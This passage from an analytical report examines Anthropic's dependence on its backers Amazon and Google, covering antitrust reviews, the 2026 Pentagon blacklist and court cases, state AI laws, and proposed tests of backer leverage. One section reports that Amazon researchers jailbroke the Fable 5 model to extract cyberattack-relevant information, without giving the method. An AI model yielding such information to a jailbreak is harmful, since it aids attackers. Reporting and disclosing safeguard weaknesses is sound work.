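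His objection to that section's predictions, which staff hedged heavily, is fair. It doesn't undermine the account of the contracts' terms, which he praised for adding to public knowledge. He was still concerned about the partnerships and wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat.

Each commissioner joined the other's statement. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) suggested looking in future at whether agreements between cloud companies and AI developers contained terms that restricted free speech, though she did not claim to have found any. A cloud company could use such terms to influence what a model tells its users, which a study of prices and market shares would miss.

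Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, drew a firmer conclusion than the agency's staff. In the FTC's press release, she said the study showed how such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of what they need and reveal sensitive information. The staff had found terms that could have these effects but had not measured the effects.

### The attempt to make Google sell

While the FTC was finishing its study, the US Justice Department was trying to end Google's ownership of Anthropic shares. The department and a group of states had sued Google over its search business in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In November 2024 the department proposed, as a remedy, that Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its stakes in AI companies that might compete with its search engine, which would have included Anthropic.

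Anthropic opposed the sale, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google as an investor would give OpenAI and its partner Microsoft an advantage. Documents obtained by The New York Times the following month showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, could own no more than 15 percent, and had no voting rights or board seat.

The department dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. It said evidence gathered since November showed that a ban on Google's AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It did not find that Google's stake was harmless. It asked instead that Google notify the government before making such investments. Anthropic objected to the notice requirement too, arguing in May that it would discourage Google from investing in smaller AI companies.

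In his September 2025 remedy decision, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, but he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app and required Google to share some search data with competitors. In December he settled further details, including a one-year limit on contracts that make Google's products the default. Google kept its Anthropic shares and was free to buy more, which it did on a much larger scale in 2026.

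### Why Anthropic wanted to keep Google

Anthropic may have opposed a forced sale of Google's shares because it needed Google. It would have kept the money Google had already invested, since another investor would have bought the shares, so it must have feared losing something else, such as future investment or Google's interest in supplying it with chips. Its argument about OpenAI and Microsoft suggests that it thought it would struggle to compete without a wealthy technology company's continued support.

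Alternatively, Anthropic may have wanted Google as a counterweight to Amazon, which would otherwise have been the only hyperscaler with a stake. Anthropic did not make this argument in its public case, but that means little, because it would have had good reason not to tell a court that it wanted protection from its largest investor.

Both readings may be right, because a counterweight is valuable only to a company that would otherwise depend too heavily on someone else. They differ on whether another rich investor could have taken Google's place. A sovereign wealth fund would have done as well if Anthropic needed only money, but a counterweight had to be a company with chips and a reason to compete with Amazon. Anthropic had little trouble raising money from others in 2025, which counts somewhat against the idea that it needed Google's cash in particular. Its later orders for Google's chips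 fit either reading, since a company may buy more chips because it needs them or because it wants a second supplier.

Anthropic may also have objected for a more ordinary reason. A company raising money does not want a court to force one of its largest shareholders to sell quickly, because a rushed sale can lower its share price. Anthropic would have had this reason to object even if Google had been only a financial investor and supplied no chips.

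The filing is therefore good evidence that losing Google would have hurt Anthropic, but only weak evidence of what Google could demand in return for staying. The case also showed a benefit of having two backers that neither view emphasises, which is protection when a court or government removes a backer that has done nothing to the laboratory. Had the Justice Department succeeded, Anthropic would still have had Amazon, whereas a laboratory backed only by Google would have lost its main investor.

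### Scrutiny after the share offering

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Khan told Axios that the backers' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic acknowledges such conflicts in its prospectus, which supports her point about the backers' incentives, but in the quoted comment she did not identify any decision that Amazon or Google had changed.

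On 26 October 2026, the day the prospectus became public, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in an investigation of AI safety, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). That demand is not a sign that the agency has reopened its inquiry into the cloud partnerships.

The earlier findings are also becoming dated. At the time of the FTC's study, Amazon and Google had invested about $10.6 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly committed to spend at least $7 billion with them. By November 2026, they had invested about $51 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $231 billion with them. Its commitments had grown from about two-thirds of their investments to more than four times as much. The CMA's conclusion that Google lacked material influence applied to the partnership as it stood in 2024, before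 almost all of this spending.

Anthropic's size would also make a British review harder to escape. The turnover threshold has risen to £100 million, or about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024. To reach it, British sales would have had to make up about 2.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but less than 0.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The CMA would still have to show that a new deal had given a backer material influence, and it would have to act within the four-month limit. For the shares that Google bought in November 2026, that period would run until March 2027.

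## The Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's positions on AI law

In 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with one of its customers, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department also buys cloud services from Anthropic's two backers, Amazon and Google. When Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, the department declared Claude a risk to its supply chain. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic.

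### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth had told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both prohibitions. Officials said the prohibitions were unnecessary because the law already forbade those uses.

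A senior official told Axios that the Pentagon was "dead serious" about cutting Anthropic off and forcing the Pentagon's own vendors to do the same. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), by the law firm Venable, quotes both orders. Also on 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, and Sam Altman said that its agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

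Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged one designation before Rita Lin, a federal judge in California. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

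| Date in 2026 | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin blocks the designation for the time being | |
| 8 April | | The court declines to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on all but one claim | |
| 25 September | | A panel upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The two courts disagreed about what the Pentagon had done. Lin found that it had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic, with an "empty invocation of national security". The D.C. Circuit's majority deferred more to the department and held that the 2018 law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing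 and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group, quotes her warning with approval.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling. The practical position has probably changed little since April, when MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could still buy it.

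### What the backers stood to lose

Taken literally, Hegseth's post of 27 February covered everything that Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, because renting it chips, reselling Claude and buying its shares are all commercial activity. Each backer would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

Amazon had government business to protect. It serves more than 11,000 government agencies and has won federal contracts worth billions of dollars, according to The Hans India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*. Google was trying to win more government business. Its Gemini models already ran in the Pentagon's unclassified systems, with their ordinary safeguards lifted, and the department was negotiating to use them in classified systems too. Google was one of the companies that might get the classified work if Claude lost it.

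The formal designation was much narrower than the post. Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of a military contract. But it still burdened contractors, as Microsoft (2026) explained in a brief to the California court. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its suppliers no such period, so they would have to start checking and rebuilding their products at once. Microsoft also feared that Hegseth might still try to ban ordinary commercial dealings with Anthropic, which made any partnership with the company riskier even where it was lawful.

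Anthropic could afford to lose the disputed contract, but it could not have withstood the loss of its suppliers. Fortune (2026) put the contract's value at about $200 million, or roughly 2 percent of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached by the end of 2025. Contracts commonly excuse a supplier whose performance becomes illegal, so the breach clauses that now discourage a backer from withholding chips might give Anthropic little protection against a valid government order.

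### Silence, then three similar statements

While the broad threat remained, Anthropic's backers did not defend it in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth around this time and declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up, two people told Albergotti (2026, *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration. Another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, so the investors' silence is weak evidence that they opposed the company's position.

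Amodei also discussed the dispute with Jassy, as ARY News reported from Reuters in *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, and some venture capital investors looked for a way to calm it. Not every investor liked Amodei's hard line. On 3 March he told an investor conference that Anthropic was trying "to de-escalate the situation", in remarks that CBS News obtained. Pressure from Jassy or Amodei's own wish to avoid a blacklist could have prompted this, but Anthropic kept its two limits.

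Amazon's first reported support was indirect. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, sent a letter expressing concern about using such a designation in a procurement dispute, without naming Anthropic. The three cloud companies stated their own positions only after Anthropic received the formal notice that day.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
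|---|---|---|---|
| Statement reported | 5 March | 6 March | 6 March |
| Basis given | Its lawyers' study of the designation | Its understanding of the designation | None in the reported statement |
| Claude outside Pentagon work | Stays available | Stays available | Stays available |
| Claude in Pentagon work | Unavailable | Not covered by its assurance | Help moving to other models on AWS |
| Support in court | Its own brief, plus trade groups | Trade groups, and some employees acting for themselves | Trade groups |

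Google, AWS and Microsoft all spoke through spokespeople, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Google said it understood that the designation "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Microsoft had made a very similar statement a day earlier.

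The sequence fits the mutual-check view. Once Microsoft had promised to keep selling Claude, Google and Amazon would have risked losing customers by dropping it. But lawyers at all three companies were reading the same designation, and Amodei had already published the same narrow interpretation, so the companies could have reached the same answer independently within a day. Rivalry would have been clearer if one cloud had offered Claude to customers another had turned away, but none of the three turned customers away.

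By contrast, the weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other models, and that it expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Lockheed earned no fees from Claude and sold mainly to governments. The clouds' interest in Claude's sales probably influenced their decision more than their rivalry did, and a sole backer would have had the same interest.

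Amazon's spokesperson said that AWS was helping military customers move to "alternatives running on AWS" (Spiegelstuff, 2026). This protected Amazon, because a customer that replaced Claude with another model on Bedrock would still pay it. Amazon had also become a backer of OpenAI on 27 February, the day OpenAI took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon, so it had a stake in both companies.

### Support in court and new investment

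Microsoft gave Anthropic the most public support of the three, although its financial stake was the smallest. On 10 March it asked the California court to suspend the designation while the two sides negotiated. It also took a position on the underlying dispute, writing that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put autonomous machines in a position to start a war. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon, so the designation directly hurt its own business, which explains its brief better than the size of its investment does.

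More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a separate brief (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They acted as individuals, so their brief does not establish Google's position. Four trade groups filed in California in March and again in the D.C. Circuit in April, according to TechNet, one of the four. Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* reported that another group, the Chamber of Progress, which Google and Amazon help fund, called the designation "a potentially ruinous sanction". Filing through a trade group let Amazon and Google support Anthropic's case without confronting the Pentagon under their own names.

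Neither backer reduced its investment. Their large new financing commitments of April came after the D.C. Circuit had refused to pause the blacklist.

The money is better evidence than the statements because it exposed both companies to losses if the dispute grew worse. The two backers may have been competing for Anthropic's orders, but a single backer would also have wanted to supply a customer growing as fast as Anthropic was that spring.

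### State AI laws

Anthropic had already disagreed with its backers over AI law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to support the ban. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times article that June and called for a federal rule requiring AI developers to publish their safety practices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

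That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against it. Amazon and Google have both supported the two groups, though a trade group's position is only a rough guide to what each member wants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

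The law applies to Google as well as Anthropic, so Anthropic had publicly supported rules that would bind one of its backers. Its business with Google continued to grow, and in October 2025 Google agreed to give Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic that October of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that favoured it. He had earlier called the company "woke" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

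These cases are only modest evidence of Anthropic's independence. SB 53 mostly required large laboratories to publish and follow policies similar to those several already had, so it placed little burden on Google. The federal ban was rejected almost unanimously, and Google would have gained nothing by punishing Anthropic for a result that Anthropic had not determined. A harder test would be a law that threatened much of a backer's revenue and needed Anthropic's support to pass.

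The episodes are better evidence about self-censorship. If Anthropic's managers avoided every subject that might displease Amazon or Google, the company would not have published its disagreement in a national newspaper. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its views on AI policy could bring "political backlash" and that it expected to continue its advocacy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But the founders started the company partly because of their concerns about AI safety, so they may speak freely on that subject and still be timid about chip orders or cloud fees, which matter more to the backers.

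### Amazon's warning about Fable

In June 2026 Amazon, one of the two backers, helped to start a new dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its more powerful Mythos model, on 9 June. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Jassy raised the problem on a call with White House officials, who suggested he speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and said that other laboratories' models worried him too.

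The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest models. It then banned foreigners from using them without a licence, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards.

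Amazon may have had good reasons to make the call. It has government customers to protect, and a source told Politico that officials had asked for its opinion of the model (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which did not name them.

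Jassy's call may not have decided the matter either. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a member of Congress who asked about Jassy that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. Kessler has an obvious reason to deny that an investor's call led to the order, but the NSA's earlier push makes his account more believable.

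Anthropic publicly disputed the importance of Amazon's finding. It called the weaknesses Amazon found "relatively simple" and said other available models could find them, GeekWire reported. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government had overreacted.

Amazon, a backer, contributed to a serious harm to Anthropic, but the reports describe no demand from Amazon and no threat to withhold chips, so this was not leverage in the sense used earlier. Amazon knows Claude well because it resells and tests the model, and officials take its warnings seriously because it runs some of their computers. Google's rivalry with Amazon did not protect Anthropic here, because Google could not sell Fable to the customers who had lost it.

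The financial relationship survived. Amazon's investment rose from $13 billion in June to $18 billion by October, and Anthropic did not cut its long-term commitment to buy Amazon's chips. An optimistic reading is that the two companies can disagree about a serious matter and still work together. A more worrying one is that Anthropic was too short of compute to risk a stronger response. There is not enough public evidence to tell which is right.

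### When one government presses both backers

An outside threat to both backers can remove the protection that their rivalry normally gives Anthropic, but not always. Suppose each backer earns 6 a year from Anthropic and 15 from the government, and the government will stop buying from any company that serves Anthropic. If Amazon obeyed, Google could refuse and take over Amazon's share, but it would then earn 12 from Anthropic and lose 15 from the government, so it would obey too. If the government's business were worth only 10, Google would do better to refuse, provided it had enough spare chips to take on the extra work.

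By this measure, Anthropic is probably safer from a purely commercial threat by the Pentagon than it was in February. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a military cloud contract worth at most $9 billion over several years. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google now average about $27.5 billion a year, most of which it made in the weeks after the designation. But the government buys much more than the Pentagon's cloud services. It also investigates mergers, grants permits and controls exports, so it could punish refusal with much more than a lost contract.

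Adding suppliers would do little to solve this problem. Microsoft is a major Pentagon contractor, and SpaceX launches military satellites. Smaller companies such as Nscale in Britain and Volta Infra in Norway are less exposed to pressure from the US government, but they cannot replace Amazon or Google, and they mostly rent out American-designed chips.

Under the June order, a willing backer could do even less. The order applied to Anthropic's models wherever customers used them, and the Commerce Department threatened criminal and civil penalties. A cloud provider could not accept a fine and keep selling Fable, because Anthropic had already switched the model off.

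Having several large partners did help Anthropic in another way, because a wider ban would hurt more companies and give more of them reason to oppose it. Microsoft and the trade groups told the courts that the designation would damage suppliers throughout the industry. This time the backers' shared interest matched Anthropic's. However, Lin's August decision that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights did not depend on how many cloud providers sold Claude.

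### Founders' control as another explanation

Neither Amazon nor Google had the votes to stop Anthropic from rejecting Hegseth's terms on 26 February. With the same charter and Amazon as its only backer, Anthropic could still have refused, even if Jassy had objected.

Rivalry between backers is more relevant to what happened afterwards. Anthropic's charter could not make Amazon or Google keep supplying it, yet both did, and both increased their investment. Their rivalry may have contributed, but the designation's narrow scope, the fees on Claude and Anthropic's rapid growth would each have given a sole backer a reason to stay.

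It is also uncertain how strongly the backers opposed Anthropic's decision. Jassy declined to defend the company to Hegseth, but that is different from asking Amodei to give in. Microsoft publicly agreed with the substance of Anthropic's two limits, and Google's chief scientist supported Anthropic's lawsuit. If Amazon and Google privately did not object to those limits, the dispute tested Anthropic's ability to defy the government more than its ability to defy its backers.

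## Conduct that would show which view is right

If Anthropic's managers quietly avoided everything Amazon or Google might dislike, outsiders couldn't distinguish the company from one whose backers never asked for anything. In both cases Anthropic would get its chips, its models would appear on every cloud, and nobody would complain.

A year without open defiance is therefore weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that if the double-dependence view is right, there is a 95 percent chance that Anthropic won't openly defy a backer in a given year, a 2 percent chance that it will defy one and go unpunished, and a 3 percent chance that it will defy one and be punished. If the mutual-check view is right, the chances are 80, 15 and 5 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should put the double-dependence view at only 54 percent after a year without defiance. After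 one unpunished act of defiance, they should instead put the mutual-check view at 88 percent. On these numbers, even a punished act would slightly favour the mutual-check view, because a company that feels dependent seldom defies a backer at all.

There is also no good single-backer case to compare with Anthropic today. Google was Anthropic's only cloud backer for a time before Amazon invested in 2023, but Anthropic's business was tiny then. OpenAI's years with Microsoft are a poor comparison because Microsoft had a licence and a veto.

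A better comparison is between Anthropic's own decisions. If the rivalry between Amazon and Google protects the company, it should be more willing to resist a backer on matters where the two want opposite things, such as where it runs its work, than where both want the same thing, such as fewer direct sales by Anthropic. If its freedom comes from the founders' votes or its cash, it should be about equally willing in both cases.

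### Seven tests

| Conduct | If the backers check each other | If Anthropic depends on both | Where outsiders could see it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets chips in a shortage | Anthropic gets what its contracts promise | The backers' own models or other laboratories come first | Usage limits, customer surveys, delivery dates | Anthropic's sales outgrew its orders |
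| Whether work moves after a dispute | New orders go to the other backer | Orders stay where they were | Announcements, suppliers' filings | Prices, chip quality, minimum commitments |
| Terms on renewal | Easier exits or lower prices | Longer commitments and fewer rights | Amended contracts, totals in annual reports | A glut or shortage of chips |
| Whether new models reach all clouds together | Anthropic sometimes rewards the more helpful cloud | It never dares to favour one, or always favours the same one | Each cloud's release dates | Engineering delays, equal-treatment clauses |
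| Use of deferral or set-off rights | Backers leave them unused in a quarrel | A backer uses them, or hints that it might | Notes to the accounts | Weak sales, or no request for money |
| Opposition to a backer on policy, and its sequel | Anthropic persists and supplies continue | Supplies slow, or Anthropic falls silent | Public statements, lobbying reports, later orders | The law cost the backer little |
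| The same demand from both backers at once | One backer gives way to win business | Both hold firm and Anthropic yields | Matching changes in fees or terms | A government order, similar costs |

### Chips in a shortage

A shortage forces each backer to choose between customers, and Amazon now faces one. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that customers have booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). In October he told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as quickly (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling that month to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

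The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by Futurum Group in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. Google putting Gemini first would produce a gap like this, but so would Anthropic's underestimate of its own growth. Anthropic also decides how much use each subscription allows, so some of these complaints may concern its pricing.

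A backer could also cause a shortage that no survey would detect. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers. If late deliveries reduced Anthropic's compute by a tenth, it could protect its customers by cutting research and development by about 15 percent. Customers would notice nothing, though the next Claude model might come out later. The best evidence would be a monthly list of what each backer promised and delivered, which neither Anthropic nor its backers publish.

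The shortage may not last. Investors are asking whether 2027 will bring a glut of AI chips, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 30 November 2026) reports that Anthropic is handing chips back to SpaceX, which has cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent. A glut would give Anthropic better alternatives to its backers, who might then treat it well for reasons that had little to do with their rivalry. But Trainium chips and TPUs could still be scarce even if Nvidia chips were plentiful.

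### Orders and contract terms

The main cloud contracts run until 2033 and 2036, so the first evidence about renewal will come from amendments and new orders. One term to watch is the right to cancel capacity that arrives late, which Microsoft granted. If Amazon offered this right while AWS was sold out, it would probably be because Amazon feared losing orders to Google. The same offer during a glut would be weak evidence of that fear, because Amazon might make it to any large customer.

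Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a cloud company smaller than Amazon, after Lambda missed a deadline for a lease. If Amazon missed a similar deadline and Anthropic didn't react, that would look like deference, but it might only reflect how hard the Amazon contract is to leave.

To see whether work moves after a dispute, outsiders have to piece together other companies' announcements, as Cape Fear Advisors did for some of Anthropic's arrangements. In a July filing, the data centre company TeraWulf disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. A CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. An order that moved from Amazon to Google might show up only as a change in much larger totals.

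Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors. Anthropic could then leave AWS without rewriting its software, although it would still depend on Amazon's chip designs. Amazon would also have more buyers for Trainium and so need Anthropic less.

### Model releases and the backers' money

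A long delay in bringing a Claude model to one cloud would need explaining, because such launches can happen fast. GeekWire reported that OpenAI's models reached Bedrock one day after Microsoft's exclusive rights ended. A same-day release on every cloud would reveal less than an unequal one, because Anthropic might have chosen to treat its backers equally or its contracts might have required it. If Google delivered extra chips and got the next Claude model two weeks before Amazon, Anthropic would be using its models to reward the more helpful backer. Amazon's response would then show whether Anthropic could do so without serious consequences.

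Sales on each cloud are harder to interpret. 鲍 reports that Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most companies using several. If he is right, Amazon will lose less by neglecting Claude. But a fall in Claude's sales on Bedrock could also mean that customers preferred another model. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's quality slipped relative to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, which could have slowed its growth without either backer doing anything.

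The backers' financing rights may never produce much evidence. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading laboratories, using Anthropic as the example. If Anthropic doesn't need Google's $10 billion, it may never ask for it, and Google would have no request to defer. Amazon's set-off right is even less likely to matter while its notes are worth far more as shares. The most revealing evidence would come if Anthropic missed a revenue target and then asked Google for money. Google would have to choose between paying and deferring, and outsiders could compare its choice with the state of the two companies' relations at the time.

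### Policy fights and shared demands

A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a bill that would cost a backer far more than the ones it has supported so far. If the backer then delivered computing capacity late, an observer would need to know what the backer had planned to deliver before the dispute to tell whether the delay was retaliation, since large construction projects often run late anyway.

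The clearest test of the two views would be for Amazon and Google to each tell Anthropic, in the same quarter, to stop offering discounts to customers who buy directly. If rivalry protects Anthropic, one of them should soon relent in exchange for a larger chip order. If Anthropic depends on both, neither would need to relent, and the share of Anthropic's sales made through their clouds would then rise, as might their fees.

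If Amazon and Google made the same demand, that wouldn't establish that they had coordinated, because their interests in direct sales are so similar. If the demand followed a government order, as when Washington restricted Fable in June 2026, it would be better evidence of the government's power than of the backers'.

### What Anthropic has to publish

As a listed company, Anthropic must publish one annual and three quarterly reports a year. Patience expects the first quarterly report to show how much of the roughly $70 billion of capacity due over the following year is in service. Anthropic could give that total without saying which supplier was late.

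American securities rules generally require a company to file an ordinary supply contract only if its business substantially depends on it, for instance because one supplier provides most of what it needs. Having several suppliers therefore helps Anthropic keep its cloud contracts private, and the rules do not require it to list those suppliers. A laboratory that bought most of its compute from one backer would probably have to file the contract, though it could black out the prices. Separate accounting rules require a company to warn readers if losing a supplier could soon harm it severely, and to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of its revenue.

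The securities rules on related parties cover directors, executives, their families and holders of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, so Anthropic can leave its dealings with them out of that part of its annual report, as it did in the prospectus. Under accounting rules, a company is also a related party if it can influence another's policies so strongly that the other might not fully pursue its own interests. If Anthropic named Amazon as a related party on this ground, it would concede much of the double-dependence view. Leaving Amazon out would show only that Anthropic and its auditor didn't think Amazon had that much influence.

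Amazon and Google have to make a similar judgement in their own accounts, because a shareholder with significant influence over a company normally records a share of that company's profits instead of revaluing its stock at the market price. Large transactions between the companies and technological dependence both count as signs of such influence. The judgement matters more now that Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic has become common stock, so the notes on Anthropic in Amazon's next annual report are worth checking.

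A listed company must also report within four business days when it signs or ends an important contract outside its ordinary business. Renting chips is probably ordinary business for Anthropic, so a dispute with Amazon might not appear in any filing until the next quarterly report.

### When the evidence is due

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | About 1.3 billion locked-up shares become free to sell, on four dates | Sales by Amazon or Google |
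| End of each quarter | Amazon's notes convert if its ownership cap leaves room | A waiver of the cap |
| January 2027 | First SpaceXAI lock-in ends | Notice from either side, with an exit from early April |
| Late January or early February 2027 | Amazon and Google's parent usually publish annual results | Share sales and new financing |
| March 2027 | Second SpaceXAI lock-in ends | Notice from either side, with an exit from the end of May |
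| By 31 March 2027 | Anthropic's first annual report | Commitments to each supplier, the clouds' share of sales |
| By 17 May, 16 August and 15 November 2027 | Anthropic's quarterly reports | Late capacity, financing drawn, new commitments |
| End of 2027 | Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS | Whether Anthropic uses it |
| Until December 2030 | Google's remaining $10 billion stays available | A request, and whether Google defers it |

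Anthropic is a non-accelerated filer, according to the cover of its November registration statement, and its reports are due by the deadlines for that status. It may publish its results earlier. Amazon's remaining $15 billion has no fixed date, but each $5 billion Anthropic draws would at least suggest that it has reached another capacity milestone.

Once the SpaceXAI lock-ins end, SpaceXAI could give notice, and Anthropic would lose a large supplier for reasons unrelated to Amazon or Google. If both backers then demanded more for their next orders, that would suggest that Anthropic's other options had been restraining them. If Anthropic gave notice instead, the backers' response would be less informative, because Anthropic might simply have found cheaper chips.

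A share sale would weaken a backer's reason for restraint. If Amazon sold half its present shares and kept its notes, it would lose about 17 cents for each dollar of value Anthropic lost, down from 24 cents if only the notes convert. But Amazon might sell because it needs money. D'Innocenzio reports that its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September. Waiving Amazon's ownership cap would matter less, since the cap does little to protect Anthropic.

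MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the four dates when locked-up shares become free to sell and says that another 1.7 billion will follow soon after Anthropic publishes its annual results. The shares Google bought alongside the offering have no lock-up, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but they are restricted securities, which a holder generally can't sell to the public for six months. The rules that require large shareholders to report their stakes promptly do not cover non-voting stock, so outsiders might learn of a sale only from the seller's next quarterly report or from a rise in the number of Class A shares. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them.

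### If Amazon delayed chips after a policy fight

Suppose in January 2027 Anthropic endorses a bill in Congress to limit the use of AI to monitor warehouse workers. Amazon lobbies against it, while Google has little at stake. Amazon has agreed to deliver 100 megawatts of new Trainium capacity each quarter that year. In February it tells Anthropic that the first block will be three months late because of a problem with the power supply.

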